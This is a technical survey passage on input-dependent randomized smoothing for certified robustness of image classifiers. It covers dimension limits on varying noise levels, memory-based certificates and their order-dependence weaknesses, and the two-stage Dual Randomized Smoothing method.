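
When d is large and the change in noise is small, the exact test is close to a simple condition. The logarithm of the density ratio is then a sum of many small terms, so it is roughly normal under the noise around either input. Moving the input by a separates the two normal distributions by a/σ₀ standard deviations, and changing the noise level separates them by √(2d) times the change in log σ. The two effects combine like the sides of a right triangle, so the certificate covers x₁ roughly when

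(a/σ₀)² + 2d (log(σ₁/σ₀))² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

When the noise levels are equal, this is the standard condition a < σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A). Any difference between the levels reduces the distance a that can be certified.

### The theorem and its thresholds

The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues turns this limit into a rigorous one. If σ₁ < σ₀, no certificate based on p_A can cover x₁ from x₀, at any distance, when

log(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 log(1 − p_A)/d,

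with natural logarithms. If σ₁ > σ₀, the same condition applies after multiplying σ₁²/σ₀² by (d − 1)/d.

Since ξ never decreases as the distance a grows, it is enough to consider a = 0, where the worst f returns B in a ball centered at x₀. By the Chernoff bound, the squared length of a standard normal vector falls below zd with probability at most (z e^(1−z))^(d/2), for any z below 1. With z = σ₁²/σ₀², if this bound is smaller than 1 − p_A, the ball that contains a share 1 − p_A of the wider noise must have a squared radius above zdσ₀² = dσ₁². The narrower noise has a median squared length slightly below dσ₁², so more than half of it falls inside the ball and the smoothed classifier returns B. Taking logarithms of the bound gives the condition in the theorem.

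For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and p_A = 0.999, the right-hand side is 2 log(0.001)/3,072 ≈ −0.0045. The left-hand side reaches that value at σ₁²/σ₀² ≈ 0.908, so σ₁/σ₀ must be at least √0.908 ≈ 0.953. In the other direction, the noise level at x₁ can be at most about 4.8% higher than at x₀. A simpler and slightly weaker version of the theorem shows how these numbers scale, because the permitted relative drop is roughly

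√(log(1/(1 − p_A))/d).

A higher p_A helps only through the square root of a logarithm.

The first number in each table cell is the smallest σ₁/σ₀ that the theorem permits. The second is the exact threshold at a = 0, calculated from chi-squared quantiles. The last column is for the highest p_A that 100,000 samples can establish.

| Dataset | d | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
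|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 / 0.968 | 0.924 / 0.942 | 0.908 / 0.923 | 0.892 / 0.905 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 / 0.984 | 0.961 / 0.970 | 0.953 / 0.961 | 0.945 / 0.952 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 / 0.998 | 0.995 / 0.996 | 0.994 / 0.995 | 0.993 / 0.994 |

Súkeník and colleagues call their bounds very tight. The ratios are close to the exact ones, but the permitted changes in noise level differ considerably. On CIFAR-10 at p_A = 0.9, the theorem leaves room for a drop of 2.7%, while the exact threshold is a drop of 1.6%. The real restriction is therefore somewhat harsher than the published thresholds.

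Estimating the runner-up's probability separately does not remove the limit, since the same argument works with p_B in place of 1 − p_A. Súkeník and colleagues say the certificate can also use such an estimate. With more than two classes, that would require a different test, because A can lose to a rival whose probability is below one half.

### From a ratio to a rate of change

These thresholds limit how fast σ(x) can change with x. The function has semi-elasticity κ if

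|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ κ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

If the noise function is semi-elastic with κ = 0.01, the noise level can change by about 1% per unit of distance. Certifying a radius of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999 requires every input within that radius to have a noise level of at least 0.953σ₀. At distance 1, the noise level can fall to e^(−κ)σ₀, so κ can be at most −log 0.953 ≈ 0.048.

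This condition is necessary but far from sufficient. Using the exact threshold of 0.961 lowers the limit on κ to 0.040. That threshold assumes the two inputs are at the same place, and any distance between them reduces the margin further. For σ₀ = 0.5, the full test at distance 1 requires κ to be at most about 0.030. With κ = 0.048, the certified radius would be only about 0.72, compared with 1.54 for constant noise.

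With a κ of 0.030, the noise can adapt little to the image. Two images must be at least 23 apart for σ to double between them. The best noise levels that Sun and colleagues measured for CIFAR-10 images ranged from 0.125 to 1.0. That eightfold change would require a distance of 69, but the pixel cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images measures only 55.4 from corner to corner.

Súkeník and colleagues sketch an argument that higher resolution leaves σ(x) less room to vary between images. Distances between images grow roughly as √d, which alone would give σ(x) more room to change. But the distance from an image to the class boundary grows at about the same rate, and certifying that distance requires noise that also grows as √d. As a result, κ has to fall as 1/d, and the permitted relative difference in noise level between two typical test images falls as 1/√d. At high resolution, even unrelated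 images would need nearly the same noise level.

### A certificate for slowly varying noise

Súkeník and colleagues used the same test to construct a valid certificate. Checking every possible neighbor of x₀ is impossible, but it is enough to check the lowest and highest noise levels that can occur at each distance. This is because, at a fixed distance, a certificate that fails for some σ₁ below σ₀ also fails for any lower level, and one that fails for some σ₁ above σ₀ also fails for any higher level. If the noise level has semi-elasticity κ, the two levels to check at distance R are σ₀e^(−κR) and σ₀e^(κR).

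Write ξ(R, σ₁) for the worst-case probability of B at distance R under noise of level σ₁. The certified radius is the largest R up to which

ξ(R, σ₀e^(−κR)) < ½ and ξ(R, σ₀e^(κR)) < ½.

The certification procedure for an input x₀ has four steps:

1. Compute σ₀ = σ(x₀).
2. Sample at that level to get the lower bound on p_A, as in the standard method.
3. Go through a fine grid of radii in increasing order and evaluate both values of ξ at each.
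4. Stop at the first radius where either value exceeds one half, and report the radius before it.

The pseudocode in the paper returns the failing radius instead of the previous one, which overstates the result by at most one grid step. The implementation searches more efficiently, first testing every i²-th grid point and then the interval where the failure occurs. On CIFAR-10, certification takes 15 to 20 seconds per image instead of 15.

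The approximate condition from before gives a formula for the loss of radius relative to constant noise at the same level and the same p_A:

R ≈ σ₀Φ⁻¹(p_A)/√(1 + 2dκ²σ₀²).

The loss does not depend on p_A, but it grows with d, κ and σ₀. The table below gives the share of the constant-noise radius that remains.

| Noise level σ₀ | CIFAR-10, κ = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, κ = 0.02 | ImageNet, κ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
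| 0.12 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 98.1% | 93.1% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% | 78.7% | 30% |

This explains why Súkeník and colleagues found that their method does best at low noise levels. Low noise certifies only small radii, and σ(x) can change only a little within a small radius.

ξ is difficult to compute when the two noise levels are close, because the test then evaluates the chi-squared functions at very large arguments, where standard routines become unstable. With semi-elastic noise, the parameter λ₀ is about 1/(4κ²σ₀²), or 40,000 for κ = 0.01 and σ₀ = 0.25, and it grows further for the smaller κ that larger images require. Súkeník and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the noise at x₁ differs from σ₀ by at least a small amount. On CIFAR-10 the assumed ratio is at most 0.9993 + 0.001 log₁₀(1 − p_A), or 0.9963 at p_A = 0.999. The certificate remains valid because a more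 extreme level can only reduce the radius, and the loss is about half a percent for confident predictions.

These minimum differences need manual tuning for each dimension and each range of p_A. The method remained too unstable for ImageNet-sized inputs, so the paper has no results at that scale. The approximate formula above is not enough to certify inputs of this size, since a certificate would also need a proven bound on the formula's error.

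### Noise levels from nearest neighbors

The certificate works for any σ(x) with a known κ. The function should also be deterministic, because small random differences in level already reduce the certified radius. Súkeník and colleagues chose

σ(x) = σ_b exp(κ(D(x) − c)),

where σ_b is a base noise level, D(x) is the average distance from x to its k = 20 nearest training images, and c is a constant. They used c = 5 for CIFAR-10 and c = 1.5 for MNIST, which makes the lowest noise level in the test set roughly σ_b.

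The triangle inequality implies that moving x by some distance changes its distance to each training image by at most that amount. The same bound holds for the average distance to any fixed set of neighbors. It still holds when the set of nearest neighbors changes as x moves, because D(x) is continuous there. The logarithm of σ(x) therefore changes by at most κ per unit of distance.

The reasoning is that an image far from all others is probably far from the class boundary and can tolerate more noise, while dense clusters of training images force the network to fit its boundary closely to them. The certificate is valid whether or not these heuristics are true.

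The resulting variation is small. With κ = 0.01, the average noise level on CIFAR-10 was about 5% above σ_b, so the average distance to the 20 neighbors was about 10. An image twice that far from its neighbors would get about 10% more noise than average.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Súkeník and colleagues compared their method with constant noise at σ = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, setting σ_b to the same value and κ to 0.01 and 0.02. They trained the networks on noisy images, as Cohen and colleagues did. Input-dependent noise gave higher certified accuracy at σ = 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at higher levels. The clearest improvement was a more gradual drop in certified accuracy at large radii, because a finite number of samples can certify a larger radius for images with more noise.

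The approximate formula reproduces this pattern for an average CIFAR-10 image. At κ = 0.01, the noise level is 5% higher than σ_b, but the penalty for varying noise counteracts this increase. The net effect is equivalent to constant noise of about 0.125, 0.258 and 0.489 for σ_b = 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5, which is a gain in the first two cases and a loss in the third.

The main comparison is biased toward input-dependent noise, which is larger on average than the baseline's constant noise. Súkeník and colleagues raised the constant levels to the averages of σ(x), which were 0.126, 0.263 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10. Input-dependent noise then had no advantage in certified accuracy at any of the three levels. The gains therefore came from a higher average noise level, not from matching the noise to the image.

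Varying the noise could still be worthwhile if it reduced accuracy less than constant noise does, or made accuracy more even across classes. The table gives averages over eight training runs on CIFAR-10, with κ = 0.01 for the varying noise. Imbalance is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten classes, in percentage points.

| Noise | Accuracy, σ_b = 0.12 | Accuracy, σ_b = 0.25 | Accuracy, σ_b = 0.5 | Imbalance, σ_b = 0.12 | Imbalance, σ_b = 0.25 | Imbalance, σ_b = 0.5 |
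|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at σ_b | 85.1% | 79.2% | 67.4% | 7.6 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| Constant at the average of σ(x) | 85.3% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 7.6 | 10.1 | 12.3 |
| Varying σ(x) | 85.2% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.0 |

The differences are tiny. Súkeník and colleagues consider none of the differences in accuracy statistically significant. The drop of 1.2 points at σ_b = 0.25 is about two and a half standard errors, so it may be real, but constant noise with the same average level lowers accuracy just as much. Class imbalance hardly changes either. On MNIST, accuracy was about 99% under all three kinds of noise.

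Differences between training runs also make small effects hard to detect. The accuracies of nine networks trained in the same way at σ_b = 0.5 had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, and Súkeník and colleagues estimate that reducing the uncertainty below 0.1 points would take about 400 runs. Repeating the certification of one network gave almost identical curves. The comparison with the raised constant level used one training run per curve, so it could miss a small advantage in certified accuracy.

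They also trained networks on images with input-dependent noise from the same formula, using a separate noise rate for training. A training noise rate of 0.04, with κ = 0.01 at certification, improved certified accuracy at large radii and lowered class imbalance at σ_b = 0.25 from 10.7 to 8.1 points, but reduced accuracy at radius zero. A rate of 0.1 greatly reduced accuracy and raised the imbalance at σ_b = 0.5 from 15.3 to 23.0 points. In a control experiment at a training noise rate of 0.01, constant training noise at the higher average level worked as well or better on CIFAR-10, so varying the noise during training had no clear benefit of its own.

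Súkeník and colleagues did not compare their method with SmoothAdv or MACER. They argue that it would also soften the waterfall for networks trained with those methods, but they do not expect it to improve accuracy or class balance. They conclude that input-dependent smoothing seems to have limited potential to improve on constant noise.

### A case where varying noise helps

The disappointing results could come from the dimension limit or from a poor choice of σ(x). Súkeník and colleagues provide some evidence on this with an experiment on artificial data, which extends their two-dimensional example of a disc with a narrow sector to as many as 400 dimensions. One class fills a narrow cone and is densest near the tip, while the other surrounds it and is densest around the same point, so an input's distance to the nearest training points is a good guide to its distance from the boundary. Heavy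 noise also shrinks the cone quickly, so a constant noise level does poorly.

They lowered κ as the dimension rose and usually chose σ_b slightly below the constant level. The table lists the accuracies at radius zero.

| Dimension | Constant σ | Accuracy | σ_b | κ | Accuracy with varying noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 94.3% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 96.0% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 94.6% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 96.3% |
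| 18 | 1.0 | 86.0% | 0.8 | 0.05 | 88.6% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 83.0% | 0.8 | 0.03 | 85.0% |
| 180 | 2.0 | 71.3% | 1.9 | 0.01 | 72.6% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 62.3% | 1.95 | 0.005 | 62.3% |

The paper also reports considerably larger certified radii. With σ_b equal to the constant level, accuracy was unchanged in 2 and 60 dimensions. The accuracy gains are small and probably uncertain. All the figures are consistent with a test set of 300 points, on which the gains amount to four to eight test points. In 400 dimensions the gain is zero.

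Súkeník and colleagues acknowledge that they designed this example to favor their method, but it shows that a well-matched σ(x) can help in moderate dimensions despite the limit. They suspect that their function fails on photographs because pixel distance is a poor measure of how the content of two images differs, and they suggest finding a distance that better reflects content. A σ(x) based on such a distance would still have to satisfy the limit on κ, measured in ordinary ℓ2 distance, for its certificates to cover ℓ2 perturbations. It could therefore improve the choice of which images get more noise without widening the range of noise levels available within a certified ball.

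### What the limit leaves open

The limit on how much σ may vary applies to the worst base classifier consistent with p_A at x₀. That classifier's output depends on the distance between a noisy copy of the input and a particular point, and it is sensitive to differences of about one percent. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, so its smoothed prediction may well survive much larger changes in σ, but the votes at a single noise level can't prove that it does.

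Sampling at several noise levels around x₀ can help. In the shell example that opens this section, also sampling at σ = 0.475 would reveal the problem with the ball-shaped classifier. Suppose that σ(x) takes only the values 0.25 and 0.5, and that class A has a certified radius of 0.6 at x₀ under the first level and 1.1 under the second. Every input within 0.6 of x₀ then returns A, whichever level it gets. This holds even if σ(x) varies quickly, provided the failure probability α covers both certificates. However, the lowest level caps the radius, here at 3.81 × 0.25 ≈ 0.95, so this approach can't certify the large radii for which one would want more noise.

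The limit also does not apply to two inputs with the same noise level, for which the worst base classifier is again a half-space. When the levels differ, no proof that relies on p_A alone can avoid the limit, because the worst-case ball is an actual base classifier with the given p_A. Sun and colleagues instead attribute the limit to proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma and say that their Lipschitz proof avoids it. Their method has more freedom because it requires σ(x) to be constant within the certified ball and lets it change by any factor outside.

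## Storing past certificates in a memory

If the noise varies slowly enough between inputs to allow a certificate, it can hardly adapt to each image. *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing* still lets the noise level be chosen freely for each image, and changes the classifier's answers instead. The deployed program records each input it classifies, with the predicted class and the certified region, and checks every new input against this record. ANCER does the same with ellipsoidal certified regions.

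### The procedure for balls

Suppose the memory holds past inputs xᵢ with classes Cᵢ and certified radii Rᵢ, and no two balls with different classes overlap. When a new input x arrives, Alfarra and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Search for the noise level at x, then compute a class C and a radius R with the standard sampling procedure.
2. Go through the stored entries and skip those with class C, since overlapping balls of the same class make no conflicting claims. For every other entry, compute the distance D between x and xᵢ.
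3. If D ≤ Rᵢ, the new input lies inside a ball that belongs to another class. Return Cᵢ instead of C, and shrink the new ball until it fits inside the old one. Its radius becomes the smaller of R and Rᵢ − D.
4. If D > Rᵢ but the two balls overlap, keep the class C and cut the radius to D − Rᵢ.
5. Add x to the memory with its final class and radius.

These rules prevent balls of different classes from overlapping. In step 3, the new ball lies inside an old one, which overlaps no ball of another class. In step 4, the cut removes any overlap. No later input can therefore lie in two balls of different classes, so step 3 always has a unique answer.

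The theorem of Cohen and colleagues gives a reason for changing the class in step 3. It implies that the smoothed classifier with the noise level of xᵢ returns Cᵢ everywhere in the ball around xᵢ. Returning Cᵢ at x therefore amounts to classifying x with the noise level of xᵢ instead of x's own.

Step 3 does not need to limit the radius to R, because R comes from votes for a class that the procedure has just discarded. The published code uses Rᵢ − D alone, which is also valid because the program returns Cᵢ throughout the old ball.

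### One example in two orders

In the one-dimensional example, the search without a memory gives class A with a radius of 1.66 at input 0 and class B with a radius of 0.05 at input 1. The table, computed with exact probabilities, shows what the memory changes.

| Order of arrival | Answer at 0 | Answer at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | A, radius 1.66 | A, radius 0.05 (0.66 in the published code) |
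| 1, then 0 | A, radius 0.95 | B, radius 0.05 |

If the input 0 arrives first, its ball covers 1, so the program returns A at 1. Without a memory, the classifier returns B from about 0.907 to 1.093, but all of these inputs lie inside the ball around 0, so the program returns A for them too.

If 1 arrives first, it keeps its class, and the radius at 0 shrinks from 1.66 to 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The memory still changes some answers. For example, the input 0.92 would get class B without a memory, but gets class A with one because it lies inside the shortened ball around 0.

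Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that certified accuracy depends on the order of the test inputs, except when no balls of different classes overlap. Súkeník and colleagues object that this dependence gives attackers a new way to change predictions. In the example, anyone who submits 0 before another user submits 1 changes that user's answer from B to A.

For images, such an attacker must guess the future input to within a certified radius. This is easy for a file that already exists but nearly impossible for a photograph not yet taken. At ImageNet resolution, two pictures of the same scene that differ by random noise of 1% in each value are about 3.9 apart, which is more than most certified radii.

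### Consistency with past answers

Until someone clears the memory, every input inside a stored ball is guaranteed to get that ball's class. This includes inputs that arrived before the ball was stored, because the trimming in step 4 excludes them from the new ball if they have a different class. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the program chooses the noise.

A robustness certificate normally guarantees that the classifier would have given the same answer if x + δ had arrived instead of x, whereas the memory only ensures the same answer if x + δ arrives in addition to x. In most attacks the clean input never reaches the classifier, because the attacker changes the image before submitting it.

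Suppose the clean input is 0, and an evaluator starting with an empty memory has computed its radius as 1.66. In deployment, the memory is also empty when an attacker submits the input shifted by 1. The memory holds no ball near 1, so the program returns B, even though the shift is less than 1.66. If the clean input arrives later, the program returns A with a radius of 0.95, which keeps the recorded certificates consistent but doesn't undo the successful attack.

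The defense is only as strong as the classifier without a memory if an attacker submits the first input. In the example, that classifier changes its answer at a distance of about 0.907 from 0. The memory cannot increase or reveal this distance, because it depends on the noise levels the search would choose at inputs that nobody has submitted.

The guarantee is useful when the clean input reliably comes first. For example, an operator could load trusted reference images into the memory before opening the system to the public. Any later copy within the certified radius of a reference would then get that reference's class. An attacker could not prevent the match, because the program compares exact distances. But the guarantee would cover only slightly altered copies of the references. A new photograph of the same person would almost certainly lie outside every stored ball.

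### Ellipsoids

Eiras and colleagues adapt the procedure to the ellipsoids that ANCER certifies, which are harder to compare than balls. Their program encloses each ellipsoid in a ball whose radius is the ellipsoid's longest semi-axis. If the centers are farther apart than the sum of the two radii, the ellipsoids can't overlap. Otherwise, the program runs an exact test.

For the exact test, let sⱼ and uⱼ be the semi-axes of the two ellipsoids along dimension j, and let Δⱼ be the difference between their centers. The ellipsoids are disjoint exactly when some t between 0 and 1 satisfies

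Δ₁²/(s₁²/t + u₁²/(1 − t)) + … + Δ_d²/(s_d²/t + u_d²/(1 − t)) > 1.

Any point in both ellipsoids satisfies both defining inequalities, and therefore every weighted average of the two with weights t and 1 − t. The left side above is the smallest value that the averaged expression takes at any point. If it exceeds 1, the ellipsoids do not intersect. The left side has a single peak as a function of t, so a one-dimensional search finds the best t. For two balls, the best t gives the condition that the distance between the centers exceeds the sum of the radii.

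For example, two ellipses each have semi-axes of 2.0 and 0.5, and their centers are 1.2 apart along the short axis. The enclosing balls have radius 2 and overlap, so the quick test fails to show that the ellipses are disjoint. With t = ½, the left side is 1.44/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.44, so they are disjoint and the program trims nothing.

If the new ellipsoid overlaps a stored one of another class, finding the largest ellipsoid that avoids the overlap is difficult, so the program uses a ball around the new input instead. The ball's radius is the smaller of the distance from the input to the stored ellipsoid and the new ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis. Even a slight overlap therefore removes the whole anisotropic gain. For example, an ellipse with semi-axes of 2.0 and 0.5 becomes a ball of radius 0.5 at most, with at most a quarter of the area. The printed formula for the radius has an entry of the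 ellipsoid's matrix in place of the shortest semi-axis, presumably by mistake.

If the new input lies inside a stored ellipsoid of another class, the program abstains and stores nothing. Eiras and colleagues explain that finding the largest ellipsoid inside another is generally hard. A smaller one would be easy to find, because an ellipsoid of the same shape, centered at the new input with margin m − q, fits inside by the triangle inequality. Here m is the stored margin and q is the distance from the stored center to the new input, measured as √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

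Abstaining also weakens the certificate's guarantee. An attacker who perturbs a stored image within its certified region can't make the classifier return a wrong class, but may make it abstain instead of returning the stored class.

For ℓ1 certificates, the regions are stretched cross-polytopes. The program checks whether the ellipsoids enclosing them overlap, which never misses a conflict but may trigger unnecessary trimming. To trim a region, it finds the point on a face of the stored region that is nearest in ℓ2 distance and uses the ℓ1 distance to that point as the new radius. Another point on the face may be closer in ℓ1, so the trimmed region can still overlap the stored one. Using the ℓ2 distance as the radius would prevent this.

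### Storing noise levels instead of classes

Wang and colleagues had already proposed a related scheme in *Pretrain-to-Finetune Adversarial Training via Sample-wise Randomized Smoothing* (2021). They first train a network with a common noise level, then fine-tune it with a noise level chosen for each training image. At test time, their method divides the input space into balls called robust regions and gives each region one noise level. According to Sun and colleagues, the method creates and stores these regions as test inputs arrive.

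Every certified ball must lie inside a single region. The noise level is then the same throughout the ball, so the standard theorem applies. Súkeník and colleagues judge the results of other input-dependent methods invalid, but they exempt this one.

The two schemes behave almost identically if each robust region is the certified ball of the first input in it. In the example, suppose 0 arrives first and creates a region of radius 1.66 with σ = 1. The input 1 then also gets σ = 1, and A wins its vote with probability 0.92, so both schemes answer A. In general, the theorem implies that every vote inside such a region returns the class of the first input, which the other scheme would have stored.

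The schemes differ when a robust region is larger than the first certified ball. A region whose inputs share a noise level can contain several classes because each input gets its own vote, whereas a region with a stored class can contain only that class.

Both schemes depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and neither fixes its answer at x + δ until some nearby input has arrived. For this reason, Súkeník and colleagues say that the memory of Alfarra and colleagues has all the problems of the scheme by Wang and colleagues. They also consider the training and test procedures of Wang and colleagues computationally demanding.

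### Why the test sets showed no conflicts

Alfarra and colleagues report that they never found two test images with different predicted classes and overlapping balls in their ℓ2 or ℓ1 experiments. Eiras and colleagues observed a few overlaps between ANCER regions, but no test image inside a region of another class. The memory therefore had almost no effect, and the published radii are essentially those given by the constant-noise formula.

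Alfarra and colleagues give three reasons. In high dimension, images lie far apart compared with the radii that smoothing can certify. Images that lie close together tend to get the same class. The noise levels also stay at or below 1.0, which keeps the radii below about 4.

The distances support the first reason. The largest radii in their CIFAR-10 results are around 2.5, so two balls can overlap only if their centers are within about 5 of each other. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its 20 nearest training images is about 10. In ANCER's ImageNet results, the memory held at most 500 images, the size of the test subset.

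However, ordinary test images are too far apart for their lack of conflicts to show whether the search would choose a different noise level, and with it a different class, at a distance of 0.5. Attack inputs, which matter for security, lie close to clean images by design. A more informative experiment would run the search without the memory at many points inside a certified ball, including points that an attack has selected, and count how often the answer changes. Alfarra and colleagues report no such experiment.

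Certified accuracy computed with a memory can also be high for a classifier with no robustness. Alfarra and colleagues point out that the memory would work with any radius. They argue that arbitrary radii would perform poorly, because large ones would force many later inputs to take a wrong class or a smaller radius, and small ones would certify little. But large radii force such changes only when inputs of different classes are close together, which was almost never the case on the test sets.

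Suppose an ordinary, undefended network is 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 and the program assigns a radius of 2 to every answer. A conflict then requires two images less than 4 apart with different predicted classes. If such pairs are as rare as the published experiments suggest, certified accuracy at radius 2 is close to 95%. All these certificates are consistent with the memory's answers, but a slightly perturbed image still fools the network if it arrives before the original. The guarantee behind a published radius comes from the smoothing theorem, not the memory, and that theorem assumes a fixed noise level.

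### Accumulated sampling errors

At the usual α = 0.001, a memory with one certificate for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images contains up to 10 wrong certificates in expectation. The chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 99.995%.

A standard evaluation on 10,000 images has the same expected number of errors, but each error affects only one image. In a memory, a wrong entry also determines the answers to later inputs in its ball and shrinks neighboring balls of other classes. These errors can't make the answers inconsistent, because the memory's rules work with any radius, but they make the program assign a class to inputs where the votes at the stored noise level don't support it.

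Most errors probably overstate the radius only slightly, since a confidence bound that fails usually fails by a small amount. Errors also can't spread through relabeling, because an input relabeled with a stored class gets a ball that lies inside the stored ball.

An operator who wants a total failure probability of 0.001 for 10,000 entries can set α = 10⁻⁷ for each. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the highest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to about 3.60σ. A memory that grows indefinitely would need an ever smaller α.

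### Running costs, parallel use and restarts

The storage grows in proportion to the number N of past inputs, and so does the time for the comparisons. Alfarra and colleagues estimate the expected cost of one answer as

Np + (1 − p)(2N + n),

where p is the probability that the new input lies in a stored ball and n is the cost of the sampling. With probability p, the program needs only N comparisons to find the ball and can skip the sampling. Otherwise it makes N comparisons to rule out every ball, samples the noise, and makes N more comparisons to trim the new region. For images, p is close to zero, so nearly every input incurs the full cost.

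On test sets, the comparisons take little computation. Comparing a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 stored images takes about 31 million subtractions, less computation than one pass through a ResNet-18, and certification needs 100,000 passes. Storage becomes a problem sooner than computation does. A million ImageNet-sized images take about 150 gigabytes at one byte per value, and ANCER's noise maps would add about 600 gigabytes at four bytes per value.

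Eiras and colleagues suggest using k-d trees, which can find nearby points without checking all of them. K-d trees are unlikely to help much with images. They split the stored points by one coordinate at a time, and 10,000 images allow only about 13 levels of splits. Differences in 13 pixel values are rarely enough to show that an image lies outside a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions.

The memory also prevents fully parallel use, as Sun and colleagues point out. If two servers receive 0 and 1 at the same moment and neither finds the other's entry, one answers A with a radius of 1.66 and the other answers B. To avoid this, the servers need a shared memory that only one can check and update at a time. The sampling, which takes nearly all the running time, can still run in parallel.

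Clearing the memory ends the guarantee for all earlier answers. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a camera that recognizes faces at the entrance to a high-security building. The operators could never restart the system, because an attacker could then exploit the predictions from the previous session. In the one-dimensional example, the program might certify A at 0 with a radius of 1.66, restart, and then answer B at 1.

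Eiras and colleagues recommend limiting the growing overhead by clearing the memory whenever operators update the deployed model, which they note happens regularly. Little is lost by doing so, since updating a standard smoothed classifier also invalidates its old certificates. However, this does not address the objection about restarts between updates, which do not affect standard smoothing.

They mainly address the computation needed for each answer by recommending offline use. Offline use also makes the order of the inputs easy to control, but it does not help against an attacker who altered an image before it entered the batch.

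To handle the order of arrival, the reported results use a "worst-case" evaluation that abstains whenever two certified regions overlap. This is stricter than the published algorithm, which abstains only when the new input lies inside a conflicting region and otherwise trims the new region. Abstaining prevents lucky relabelings from raising the reported accuracy. In deployment, however, an attacker could use it to block answers, because the system would refuse every input that falls in a region the attacker has already claimed for another class.

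## Noise levels certified to be constant around each input

The scheme of Wang and colleagues keeps the noise level constant inside every certified ball, but it needs a memory to do so. Sun and colleagues get the same property from a function σ(x) that depends only on the input. Their method, Dual Randomized Smoothing (Dual RS), came out of ETH Zürich in December 2025, and they presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. One smoothed classifier picks the noise level, a second one uses that level to classify the image, and each stage has its own certificate. (Xia and colleagues had used the same name in 2024 for a different method.)

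### The theorem

Suppose σ(x) takes a single value throughout the ball of radius R_σ around x₀. Let R_c be the usual certified radius at x₀, computed with the level σ(x₀). Then the deployed classifier returns the same class at every x whose distance from x₀ is below both R_σ and R_c. The proof takes three lines:

1. Since x lies within R_σ of x₀, σ(x) = σ(x₀), and so g(x; σ(x)) = g(x; σ(x₀)).
2. Since x lies within R_c of x₀, the theorem of Cohen and colleagues for the constant level σ(x₀) gives g(x; σ(x₀)) = g(x₀; σ(x₀)).
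3. Together, g(x; σ(x)) = g(x₀; σ(x₀)), which is the statement about the deployed classifier.

The deployed program does not need to detect whether anyone has altered its input, and the values of σ outside the ball do not matter. The argument also holds for noise that differs between dimensions, as long as the covariance matrix is constant in the ball. The certified region is then the part of the ellipsoid inside the ball. Sun and colleagues use only isotropic noise.

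One way to guarantee that σ(x) is locally constant without a memory is to compute it with a neural network and verify that network with a deterministic method, but such methods require a lot of computation and scale poorly. Sun and colleagues instead smooth the network that computes σ(x), so the standard certificate applies to its output.

### What removes the dimension limit

Sun and colleagues say their Lipschitz proof avoids the dimension limit identified by Súkeník and colleagues. The proof starts from a lemma on smoothed scores that holds for a fixed σ, given in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) by Salman and colleagues.

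The choice of proof makes no difference here. Sun and colleagues extend the lemma only to pairs of inputs that share a noise level, and for such pairs the half-space argument gives exactly the same radius. The three lines above hold however R_c was derived, and Sun and colleagues reason the same way when they prove the version of the theorem that allows for sampling error. The limit does not apply because the theorem never requires comparing two different noise levels inside the ball. For pairs with different levels, a Lipschitz proof does no better than any other.

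Local constancy gives σ(x) much more freedom than slow variation does. On typical CIFAR-10 settings, certifying a radius of 1 under the semi-elastic scheme required two images to be at least 23 apart for the noise level to double. With locally constant noise, two images that each have a certified radius of 1 can have any noise levels once they are 2 apart, because their certified balls no longer overlap. Typical CIFAR-10 images are several times that distance apart.

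Sun and colleagues also formalized their results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. This confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but it does not cover the code that runs the experiments.

### Two smoothed classifiers in sequence

The system chooses σ from a short list, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The variance estimator is an image classifier whose "classes" are the levels on that list. Both stages use a diffusion model that removes the noise in a single step before the network sees the image, as in the fixed-noise classifiers by Carlini and colleagues that serve as the baseline. To certify an image x, the program works as follows:

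1. Draw N copies of x with noise of the fixed level σ_e = 1.0, remove the noise, and let the estimator vote on a level. The winner is σ(x).
2. Compute a lower confidence bound on the winner's probability with failure probability α/2, and convert it into R_σ with the usual formula at level σ_e.
3. Draw N new copies with noise of level σ(x), remove the noise, and let the classifier vote on the class.
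4. Compute R_c from that vote, again with failure probability α/2.
5. Return the class and the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

The two error probabilities add up to at most α, whether or not the errors are independent. Splitting α reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 samples, σ = 1 and an even split, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288 at an observed p_A of 0.99, and from 0.2409 to 0.2401 at 0.6. The largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify falls from about 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

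Suppose the estimator, which uses a noise level of 1.0, picks σ = 0.5 with probability 0.90. Then R_σ = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.90) ≈ 1.28. If the classifier returns the top class with probability 0.99 under noise of 0.5, R_c = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 1.16. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 1.16, which is the same as for a classifier that uses σ = 0.5 everywhere. With 10,000 samples at each stage, the two radii shrink to about 1.23 and 1.10. If the estimator picked 0.5 with probability 0.80 instead, R_σ would limit the certified radius to 0.84, even though R_c is 1.16.

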